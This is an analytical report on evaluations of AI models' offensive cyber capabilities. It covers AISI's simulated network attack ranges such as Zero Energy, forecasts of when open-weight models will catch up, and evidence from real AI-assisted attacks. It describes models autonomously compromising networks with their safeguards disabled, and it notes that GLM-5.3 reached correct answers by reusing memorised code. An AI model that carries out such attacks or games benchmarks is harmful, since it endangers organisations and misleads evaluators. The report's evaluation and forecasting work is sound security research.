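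Horizon estimates for cyber tasks have not kept up with the models. In late November 2026, AISI's publications list showed no horizon study after May's, so there was no published AISI estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The institute had said in May that it was building harder tests, including simulated networks with active defences. On 1 December it announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest network the first time AISI used it, and called progress since April "striking", as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. The network had taken five months to build. At AISI's February doubling time, models' horizons slightly more than double in that period, so a test that is hard enough when its designers start work may be too easy by the time they finish.

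## Simulated network attacks as milestones

AISI sorts its narrow cyber tasks into levels by the skill a person would need to solve them. Models succeeded on under 9% of apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and around 50% in 2025. In 2025, a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time. Tasks at that level can require up to ten years of experience. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced these figures in a December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

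AISI's difficulty levels were useful for describing what models could do, but not for predicting it. A straight line through the apprentice scores would have implied a gain of about 20 points a year, with models completing nearly all apprentice tasks in another two and a half years. Four months after the announcement, Claude Mythos Preview completed 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

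Narrow tasks, however hard, also don't show whether a model can combine many skills over hours or days, remembering what worked and recovering from mistakes. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* says the institute has built harder and harder tests since 2023 to keep pace with AI, and cyber ranges are the most demanding of these. For AISI's early ranges, experts built a network of machines and services and planted a chain of vulnerabilities leading to a goal. The model started with access to the network, so these ranges didn't test whether it could break in.

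The first time a model completes a range is also a clear event for forecasters to predict, and it is easier to explain to a minister than the slope of a trend line.

### What testers measure on a range

Testers can count how many steps a model completes, how many of its runs reach the end, and how much each success costs. The number of steps shows progress long before any model finishes. The share of finished runs is closer to what an attacker cares about, and it can rise very suddenly. If a range has n steps, and a model has the same chance p of getting through each of them, then:

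P(finishing) = pⁿ

In a simulated network attack with 32 steps, a model that completes each step 90% of the time will finish only about 3% of its runs. At 96.3% per step it finishes 30%, and at 98.4% it finishes 60%. An improvement of about two percentage points per step can therefore double the finishing rate, and a forecaster who tracks only finished runs may see no progress for a long time and then a sudden, large increase.

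The steps in a simulated attack aren't equally hard, so the number a model completes is a less reliable early warning. When AISI tested Mythos Preview on a 32-step range in April 2026, the model finished three of ten runs and completed 22 steps on average, so the seven unfinished runs must have averaged about 18. They would have averaged about 12 if every step had been equally hard. The model probably got through the early steps easily and then failed at a few difficult ones. Models can stay stuck at such a step for several generations, or one new skill may get them past it, and the average number of steps is little help in predicting which will happen.

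Ten runs is also a small sample. A model that finishes three of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65% (the 95% confidence interval), and for six of ten the interval is 26% to 88%. Modest differences between models on the same cyber range may be due to chance.

The cost of a success depends on the failures too:

expected cost per success = cost per run / share of runs that succeed

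At $100 a run, a model that finishes three runs in ten costs about $333 per success. This assumes the attacker can try again after failing. That is true on a range without defenders, but in a real company a failed attempt may alert the security team.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

For its first range study, in early 2026, AISI tested seven models on two custom-built ranges. The Last Ones simulates an attack on a weakly defended company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, from gathering information to taking over the whole network. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment.

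Estimates of how long ranges take humans are as uncertain as those for narrow tasks. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* gives about 20 hours for The Last Ones, while a reader's comment under the blog post *Security Jujitsu* quotes an AISI paper that gave about 14. At the doubling time AISI estimated in February, the difference equals two and a half months of progress.

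No publicly released model had completed The Last Ones before April 2026. Mythos Preview then finished it in three of ten runs but did not complete Cooling Tower. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that in May a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten runs. Cooling Tower has less than a quarter as many steps as The Last Ones, but models first completed it later, so the number of steps is a poor guide to which range is harder.

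AISI considers these gains largely a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working without supervision, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If that is right, forecasters can't rely on developers' plans for cyber training to predict when a model will first complete the next range, because a company may build that model mainly to write software.

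AISI qualified these results in April, warning that the ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The institute said it would build hardened and defended ranges next.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated workstation for administrators, encrypted internal traffic, and software that automatically blocks some malicious activity. AISI told models to obtain an administrator's credential for the research section, and gave them no hints or internet access.

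The biggest change in Zero Energy was that nobody had planted a route to the goal. The designers of The Last Ones had built one in, so they knew a solution existed. In Zero Energy they didn't know of one, and the NCSC's review found no complete route either, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, a Spanish-language news report. If every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether the models were too weak or the task was impossible.

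On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| Range | Network | Model | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small company, weakly defended, planted route of 32 steps | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
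| The Last Ones | Same | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Same | Mythos Preview, later version, May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system, planted route of 7 steps | Mythos Preview, later version, May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company, no planted route | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Same | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | Same | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

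Twelve successes in twelve runs are much stronger evidence than six in ten. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding in all 12 runs. However, the result holds only for this network, and more runs on it would not show how a model would do on a different one.

The two Astra models finished the range equally often, but the newer one was faster and cheaper. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, Help Net Security reports, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The newer model came out about ten weeks after the older one and cost 39% as much to run. Headlines about a five-hour break-in referred to its fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. By measuring time and cost, testers can keep learning from a range for a while after models begin to solve it every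 time.

### What AISI expected

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range. Diario TI reports that AISI expected no public model to complete it during 2026. If a model released in December solved the range the following February, only the first prediction would be wrong. Both predictions failed, because GPT-6 Astra had been available since September and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

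Neither outlet reports who at AISI made the prediction, when, or with what probability. The clearest statement from a named person came after the result, when Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, told The Guardian, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Qubit's *Öt óra kellett az OpenAI modelljének* (2026), a Hungarian account of the Guardian's story, adds that he had thought it might hold for months.

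How wrong the prediction was depends largely on when AISI made it, and that date is missing. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to Diario TI. If it made the prediction just before then, it was claiming only that no model released in the next seven weeks or so would solve the range. If it made the prediction when work on the range began, probably by June, the forecast covered more than half a year and several new models. If it made the prediction after 3 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the prediction was already wrong, because that model could solve the range but AISI had not yet tested it.

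The missing probability also matters. If an AI completes the range within the year, a forecaster who gave a 60% chance that none would hasn't done anything wrong, but one who gave 97% should explain why they were so confident.

Even so, AISI's errors look systematic. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian report based on AISI's statement, says that progress in 2026 outran the institute's forecasts even though it had kept revising them upwards all year. A well-calibrated forecaster revises upwards about as much as downwards, since anyone who expects to raise a forecast later should raise it now. A year of upward revisions suggests that AISI consistently gave too little weight to each surprise. Its trend lines for narrow tasks had the same problem.

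AISI probably couldn't have predicted this result from its earlier ranges. A model can complete a planted route by finding what the designers left. To solve Zero Energy, the Astra models had to do original security research, which AISI had not seen on its other ranges. GPT-5.6 Sol came close to completing The Last Ones in July, The Decoder reports, and then failed Zero Energy completely. Those results gave no indication that the next model would succeed every time.

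Zero Energy has no planted route, so it also has no fixed series of steps for testers to count, and the published results record only success or failure. They show that the ability appeared somewhere between Sol and Astra, but not how close Sol came to succeeding or how much harder AISI could have made the range before Astra failed. An institute that wants advance notice from its next range will need a measure of partial progress that doesn't depend on knowing the route beforehand.

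AISI sees no sign that progress in cyber capabilities is about to slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This view is understandable after the past year, but the statement includes no date or event, so nobody will be able to tell in a year whether it was right.

### The caveats, and why AISI still calls the result a floor

AISI listed many caveats to the result. It had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the test shows what the models can do but gives little evidence of what a customer could get them to do. The range had automated protection on its machines, but no security team and no people or AI systems responding to alarms. AISI had also turned off some of Windows' built-in protections, including one that guards stored login details, because they didn't work well inside the simulation. The software lacked security updates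 from September 2026 onwards.

The most awkward caveat is that AISI mistakenly gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the network's designers had intended, although the models still had no login details. As a result, they began "from a position of assumed compromise", according to an AISI statement quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI missed the error when it reviewed the range. It plans to correct it in the next version, where some runs will start inside the network and others outside.

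The simulated network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. It isn't obvious whether this made the task easier or harder. A real company's cloud provider may defend part of its network well, but the company has more to defend, and it tends to have old software, machines its staff have forgotten about and employees who click on malicious links. The NCSC thinks Zero Energy was probably better protected than many real corporate networks.

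AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". It says that better tools, larger budgets or a person guiding the model could all improve the results, and that the models' novel behaviour suggests abilities the test didn't capture. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

The claim is convincing for the models' general ability, because both Astra models succeeded in every completed run and the range was too easy to show their limit. It is less convincing for Zero Energy itself, because the setup error and the disabled protections may have made the range easier than AISI intended. GPT-6.2 Astra might have solved the intended version in all 12 runs or in only five. AISI will have to run the corrected range to find out, since a larger computing budget would not settle the question.

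The level of AI capability that matters for an organisation's own planning is lower still. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results were not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. This fits the evidence well, since an attacker who can choose among thousands of companies needs only some of them to be weaker than Zero Energy. He also told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

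### What Zero Energy says about OpenAI's Critical level

According to Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026), AISI believes the findings support OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models have reached its Critical level. When OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra that rating in September, the evidence it published was about zero-days in individual products. Zero Energy is relevant to the other way a model can qualify, which is to devise and carry out a whole attack on hardened targets, using a novel strategy and given only a high-level goal.

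The evidence is strongest on novelty. There was no planted route for the models to find, and AISI saw them form hypotheses, test them and build their own tools. They also worked without human help. AISI had disabled their safeguards, but that doesn't weaken the evidence, because the Critical definition is about what a model can do.

Whether Zero Energy was a "hardened target" is more debatable. The NCSC's view of the network's security supports calling it hardened, but the disabled protections and missing updates count against that. OpenAI's definition doesn't say whether a hardened target must have people watching it. A company that spends heavily on security would usually count its security team as part of its defences, and by that standard Zero Energy was only partly hardened.

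The result is weakest as evidence that the models could carry out a whole attack. They started with access that a real intruder would first have to gain, and their goal was to obtain a single credential. They didn't have to find and steal the company's research, or stay hidden while doing so. The goal also wasn't especially high-level, because AISI specified exactly what to obtain, though the models had to work out how.

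Zero Energy makes the Critical rating more credible but does not fully meet the condition about whole attacks. That condition matters most for forecasting when AI will be able to attack a well-run company from start to finish.

### Networks with defenders

AISI's early ranges had almost no defences. In July, AISI wrote that they lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. The later Zero Energy range had strong security settings and automated protection, but nobody to respond to an intrusion. AISI planned in April for ranges that are both hardened and defended, and has so far fulfilled the first half.

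Adding defenders would change more than the difficulty, because they put the attacker under time pressure. Suppose, for illustration, that a security team has a one-in-ten chance in every hour of noticing an intruder and shutting it out. The chance of surviving an attack of t hours is then:

P(survival) = 0.9ᵗ

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have a perfect record on the present range. With this security team, an attack as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would survive about 20% of the time, compared with about 1% for one as long as GPT-6 Astra's median run. An attack as short as GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run would survive 57% of the time.

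The rate of detection is unknown and would depend on how conspicuous the model was and how long it took. The test had no penalty for setting off alarms, so the models' behaviour in it is a poor guide to how easily a security team would catch them. Haigh said the results gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable team. According to Diario TI, he expected such attacks to be detectable but warned that this helps only if defenders react in time. A small firm with nobody on duty at weekends might not see an alarm until Monday.

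Ranges with live defenders will be harder to use as milestones. Every run on Zero Energy uses the same network, whereas human defenders get tired, learn from earlier runs and differ from one another. Testers could make conditions more repeatable by using AI defenders, but those will improve too. If a new model succeeds less often than its predecessor did a year earlier, the attacker may be weaker or the defenders may be stronger. Testers could run each new model against both an old defender that stays fixed and the best one available. The first result would track attackers' ability, and the second would be a better guide to what happens to real companies.

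### Difficulty levels in FrontierCyber

A single range gives forecasters one event to predict, and once a model has solved it, they have to wait for the next range. Irregular, the security firm that worked with AISI on token budgets, has a test suite called FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware and grades its challenges as Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite.

If testers grade the difficulty of challenges before running any model, forecasters can predict which grade of challenge models will solve next, and by when, and nobody can later adjust those predictions to fit the results. Grading first also avoids the bias that would arise if testers called a challenge "hard" because today's best model had failed it. Some of those failures would be bad luck, so the next model would tend to do better on the "hard" challenges even if it were no more capable.

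They are only useful for this if what people consider hard is also hard for models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the success rates of two OpenAI models:

| Grade | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did about equally well on the three lower grades, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. If each grade has only a few challenges, chance may explain part of this. Otherwise, the grades measure something other than what makes a challenge difficult for a model. Either way, a forecaster can't assume that models will master Medium, then Hard, then Elite at regular intervals.

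Astra more than quadrupled Sol's score on the Easy challenges, which is another warning because Sol's 14% would have suggested that it was far from mastering even these. Irregular's other suites also show a large jump. Average success rose from 27% to 59% on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry a full attack from planning to completion and recover from failures. Astra also solved 20 of the 22 Atomic challenges, which test narrower skills, at least once. The rise from zero to a perfect record on Zero Energy between the same two models was an extreme case of a jump that also appeared in another organisation's tests.

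FrontierCyber's Elite grade has the most room left for forecasting. Neither model solved any Elite challenges, and judging by Zero Energy, a score of zero is of very little use in predicting how the next model will do. But a model solving an Elite challenge is a well-defined event that has not yet happened. If a forecaster published a probability today that some model will do so by June 2027, others could score that forecast, unlike AISI's reported expectation for Zero Energy.

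## How soon open-weight models catch up

The forecasts discussed so far concern the best model anywhere, which in AISI's tests since 2023 has always been a closed model. People can use a closed model only through its developer, which is how OpenAI could restrict Astra. Policy bodies also forecast when an open-weight model will be able to do the same things. The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor or ban its users or withdraw the model, and anyone who has the weights (the model's parameters) can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests.

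Until that date, defenders can use the closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. The second forecast is therefore an estimate of how long defenders have for this work. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic researchers, reports that organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

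### Measuring the lag

Researchers look for the earliest closed model that scores about the same as an open-weight model on the same tests, then subtract the release dates:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the matching closed model

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, applies this method to two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. AISI tested them on 70 of its narrow cyber tasks, with five attempts per task and its usual limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February, so it lagged by four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged by five months.

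The lags were longer on cyber ranges. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network with 32 steps, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the cyber frontier when it came out. DeepSeek's lag on this range must have been more than seven months, so AISI's headline figure of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek.

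AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a cyber skill or because it struggles with long tasks in general. Still, one would expect a longer lag on ranges if open-weight models are slightly less reliable at each step, since small differences multiply over a long attack. For forecasts of attacks on whole networks, a lag closer to seven months is probably the better estimate.

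AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025. The gap seems to have narrowed, but two periods are too few to extrapolate from. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not tune its setup to maximize their performance.

Other groups' estimates of the lag mostly fall in the same range, including Lyptus's estimate of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) agreed with AISI that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6. CAISI also estimated that DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged by about eight months on an aggregate measure of capability.

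### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was one of two more Chinese models that came out within weeks of AISI's study. Moonshot launched it on 16 July and later released its weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it together on a simulated network attack called The Last Ones. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

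These results give two different lags. Measured by average steps completed, Kimi K3 was about five months behind Opus 4.6, for which AISI had reported an average of 16. Measured by the date of the first completed attack, it was just over three months behind Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. The shorter lag makes Kimi K3 look stronger than the evidence supports, because Mythos Preview finished three runs in ten and Kimi K3 only one, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

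| Open-weight model | Test | Closest earlier closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones, average steps | None (below Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones, average steps | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
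| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones, average steps | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 5 months |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones, first completed attack | Claude Mythos Preview | Just over 3 months |

Kimi K3 was much further from the frontier at developing exploits. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

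Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and released the weights about two weeks later. When Anthropic tested it on ExploitBench, it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). A difference that small could easily be chance. On this measure, GLM-5.3 was four months behind Mythos Preview when it launched and nearly five months behind when people could download it. The later date is better for forecasting misuse. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison, since it competes with Z.ai and argues for restricted access.

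Estimates from parties with less at stake differ by up to three months. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the US government puts GLM-5.3 around four months behind leading American systems. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Barry, bases its estimate of six to seven months on Epoch's cyber index. A lag of "four to seven months" is therefore best read as partly a disagreement about measurement, not only a difference between models.

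### The NCSC's forecast for 2027

On 1 December 2026, after the two Astra models solved AISI's Zero Energy range, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which forecast when open models would catch up. In it, Peter Haigh put AISI's estimate of how far open models lag at four to six months, although AISI had published four to seven. He concluded that "Astra-comparable cyber capabilities will likely become available in open models during 2027", as quoted by Help Net Security.

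Adding the lag to Astra's release date gives much more specific dates. The NCSC did not say which Astra model an open-weight model would have to match, so the table covers both.

| Lag | To match GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) | To match GPT-6.2 Astra (mid-November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 months (NCSC's wording) | January to March 2027 | Mid-March to mid-May 2027 |
| 4 to 7 months (AISI, 2026) | January to April 2027 | Mid-March to mid-June 2027 |
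| 6 to 10 months (AISI, 2025) | March to July 2027 | Mid-May to mid-September 2027 |

Every date in the table falls in 2027. For GPT-6 Astra, the NCSC's forecast would be right with any lag between about 4 and 16 months, even one twice AISI's upper figure. This range makes the forecast fairly safe but less useful for planning. A hospital that reads "during 2027" may schedule its repairs for the autumn, although the lag used in the forecast implies the first four months of the year.

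### Whether open-weight models will repeat the jump

AISI warned in July that the lag it measured does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Both open-weight models it tested had matched closed models from before those jumps. If the best closed models suddenly improve by twice the usual amount, other developers may not catch up in the usual time.

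The method is also biased toward short lags, because it measures the lag for a level of ability only once an open-weight model has reached that level. Astra had reached its level three months before the NCSC made its forecast, but that level can't lengthen the measured lag until an open-weight model matches it. A level that takes two years to match would be missing from the figures for those two years.

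GLM-5.3 is the best evidence so far that the lag between frontier and open-weight models can hold even when frontier capabilities jump. In June, AISI said that open models could soon gain abilities like those of Mythos Preview, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. "Could soon" is too vague to score, but an open model reached that level in exploit development within about two months. Open-weight developers can also improve their own models quickly. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports Z.ai's own figures for ExploitBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% two months later. Z.ai says it used the same base model and only added further training. Astra has scored 100% on the same benchmark.

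The evidence on whole attacks is less favourable to the NCSC's forecast. When Irregular ran GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios from CyScenarioBench, its test of full attacks, the model completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 had used code memorised in training in about 80% of the successful runs it examined, which is a reason to distrust some of the high scores on finding vulnerabilities. Closed models do this too, so it doesn't necessarily change the lag, but it makes any match between open and closed models on public software less convincing.

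A November test by the company Vals found a much smaller gap. On simulated company networks, a DeepSeek model completed an average of 73% of tasks, against 81% for a restricted OpenAI cyber model, according to The Geek's Russian-language report *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. Tests like this can understate the gap if most of the tasks are easy for both models. AISI's published results for Zero Energy, which sharply separated OpenAI's own models, include no open-weight model.

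The way open-weight developers catch up may also affect how soon their models can carry out cyberattacks. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distillation, or training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced offensive requests, so those outputs would contain little about hacking. The Decoder suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 was strong in general but weak at exploits. If so, the restrictions on Astra may slow developers who train models on its outputs, as well as its users.

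Measurements conflict on whether cyber skills spread more slowly than others. Epoch AI's figures suggest that they do, since they put the average lag in general capability since January 2026 at four months, shorter than the lag in cyber. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, whose cyber abilities matched those of a model from February while its overall abilities matched those of one from December. Distillation may partly explain Kimi K3's results, but it is a weak reason to expect a long delay for every open-weight model.

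### Cost, withheld weights and theft

AISI compared models at equal token budgets, but attackers pay in money. At the developers' list prices, a run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore buy about 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is:

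P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At Kimi K3's success rate of one in ten, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 65% of the time, provided no defender reacted to the failures. A cheap model that sometimes succeeds can therefore be nearly as useful as a reliable one. But retrying doesn't help a model that always gets stuck at the same step, and open-weight models aren't always cheaper. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that in a test by the security firm A Security, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.81 per confirmed vulnerability, but GLM-5.3 cost $10.49, slightly more than the cheapest closed model.

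Attackers also don't have to wait for a model as good as Astra. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users, and the model produced working exploits for about $1,000 of computing. The NCSC's date is for when models reach one level of ability, but some serious uses are possible well below it.

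The forecast assumes that somebody will publish the weights. The leading open-weight models in these studies all came from Chinese companies, so a few decisions there could change the date by a year or more. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it, then released them under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A developer more worried about the next model could keep it behind its own service indefinitely. Forecasters would do better to estimate the two steps separately:

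P(open Astra-level model in 2027) = P(a developer builds one) × P(it releases the weights in time, if built)

Multiplying made-up values of 90% and 80% gives 72%. The measured lag is mainly evidence about the first factor. Past releases provide some evidence about the second, but those models were less dangerous than Astra.

Theft could bring the danger forward even if open-weight developers don't catch up. If someone stole Astra's weights and put them online, the lag would be however long the theft took, which no one could have predicted from trends in open-weight models. If the thief kept the weights private, they would have an unrestricted Astra even though the NCSC's forecast had not come true.

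### What would settle the forecast

The NCSC did not define "Astra-comparable", so checking its forecast requires choosing a test. The clearest would be to run the best open-weight models on the version of Zero Energy that GPT-6 Astra solved every time, with the same budget. If a model that anyone could download by 31 December 2027 succeeded in nearly every run, that would strongly confirm the forecast, especially if the model also matched Astra on flaws disclosed too recently for it to have memorised them. The forecast would have been wrong if the best open-weight models still failed nearly every run at the end of that year. AISI plans to correct the range's setup error, and will have to retest Astra if it uses the corrected version.

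A mixed result is quite possible, because GLM-5.3 performed so differently on exploits and on whole attacks. A model might match Astra at exploit development but finish Zero Energy in three of twelve runs. The NCSC could avoid a later dispute by saying now whether that would count as catching up.

If no open-weight model has matched GPT-6 Astra by 3 April 2027, seven months after its release, the lag AISI measured will not have held for this jump, though the NCSC could still be right. A match before January would mean that the NCSC's forecast was too late. Either conclusion requires somebody to run the tests promptly, and in late November AISI's publications list showed no update to its July lag study.

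## What real attacks show about AI use by attackers

Only real attacks show how many attackers use AI and for which parts of an attack. The evidence from 2025 was fairly reassuring. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, found that attackers mainly used consumer AI tools to improve operations they were already running, according to ITPro's *Foreign states ramp up cyber attacks on EU*.

This had changed by the autumn of 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency largely blames freely available attack frameworks, which let AI models operate ordinary hacking tools, combined with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. But it says that none of the weaknesses attackers are exploiting are new, and that the frameworks don't let them do anything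 a typical attacker couldn't already do.

Attackers use AI agents, but for much easier work than breaking into AISI's hardened Zero Energy network. How much this help matters depends on which parts of an attack took the most effort without AI.

### Google DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) set out a way to find the stages of an attack that take a lot of time, money or expertise. They argue that the main danger of frontier AI is a sharp drop in what those stages require. They propose tracking this much as statisticians track inflation, by choosing a basket of typical attacks and repeatedly measuring how much AI reduces the time, money and expertise needed to carry them out.

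To choose the basket, the team analysed over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, spanning more than 20 countries and catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. It also used a public database of major incidents and breach investigations by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. It chose seven attack types that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malware, denial of service (overwhelming a service so that it stops working), interception of communications, zero-day attacks, and two kinds of attack on websites (SQL injection and cross-site scripting).

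The team then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that hold attackers up most. It asked ten offensive-security experts at Google about thirteen historic attacks, including the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, the WannaCry ransomware and the data theft from the credit agency Equifax. Each expert took two attacks and estimated how many working days and how much money a median Google security expert would need to repeat each stage without AI. Seven attacks had two experts, who saw each other's estimates and could revise their own. The other six had one expert, and a second commented anonymously. The team converted the days to dollars at $500,000 a year and called any stage that made up at least 10% of an attack's cost a bottleneck.

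| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (preparing the malware or exploit) | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives (theft, encryption or sabotage) | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation (using a flaw) | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery (getting the malware to the target) | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control (directing compromised machines) | 3 | 6% |
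| Installation (securing a lasting foothold) | 2 | 3% |

The SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020 distorts the third row. Excluding that campaign, the share for actions on objectives drops from 18% to 11%, and the average cost drops from $525,000 to $16,500.

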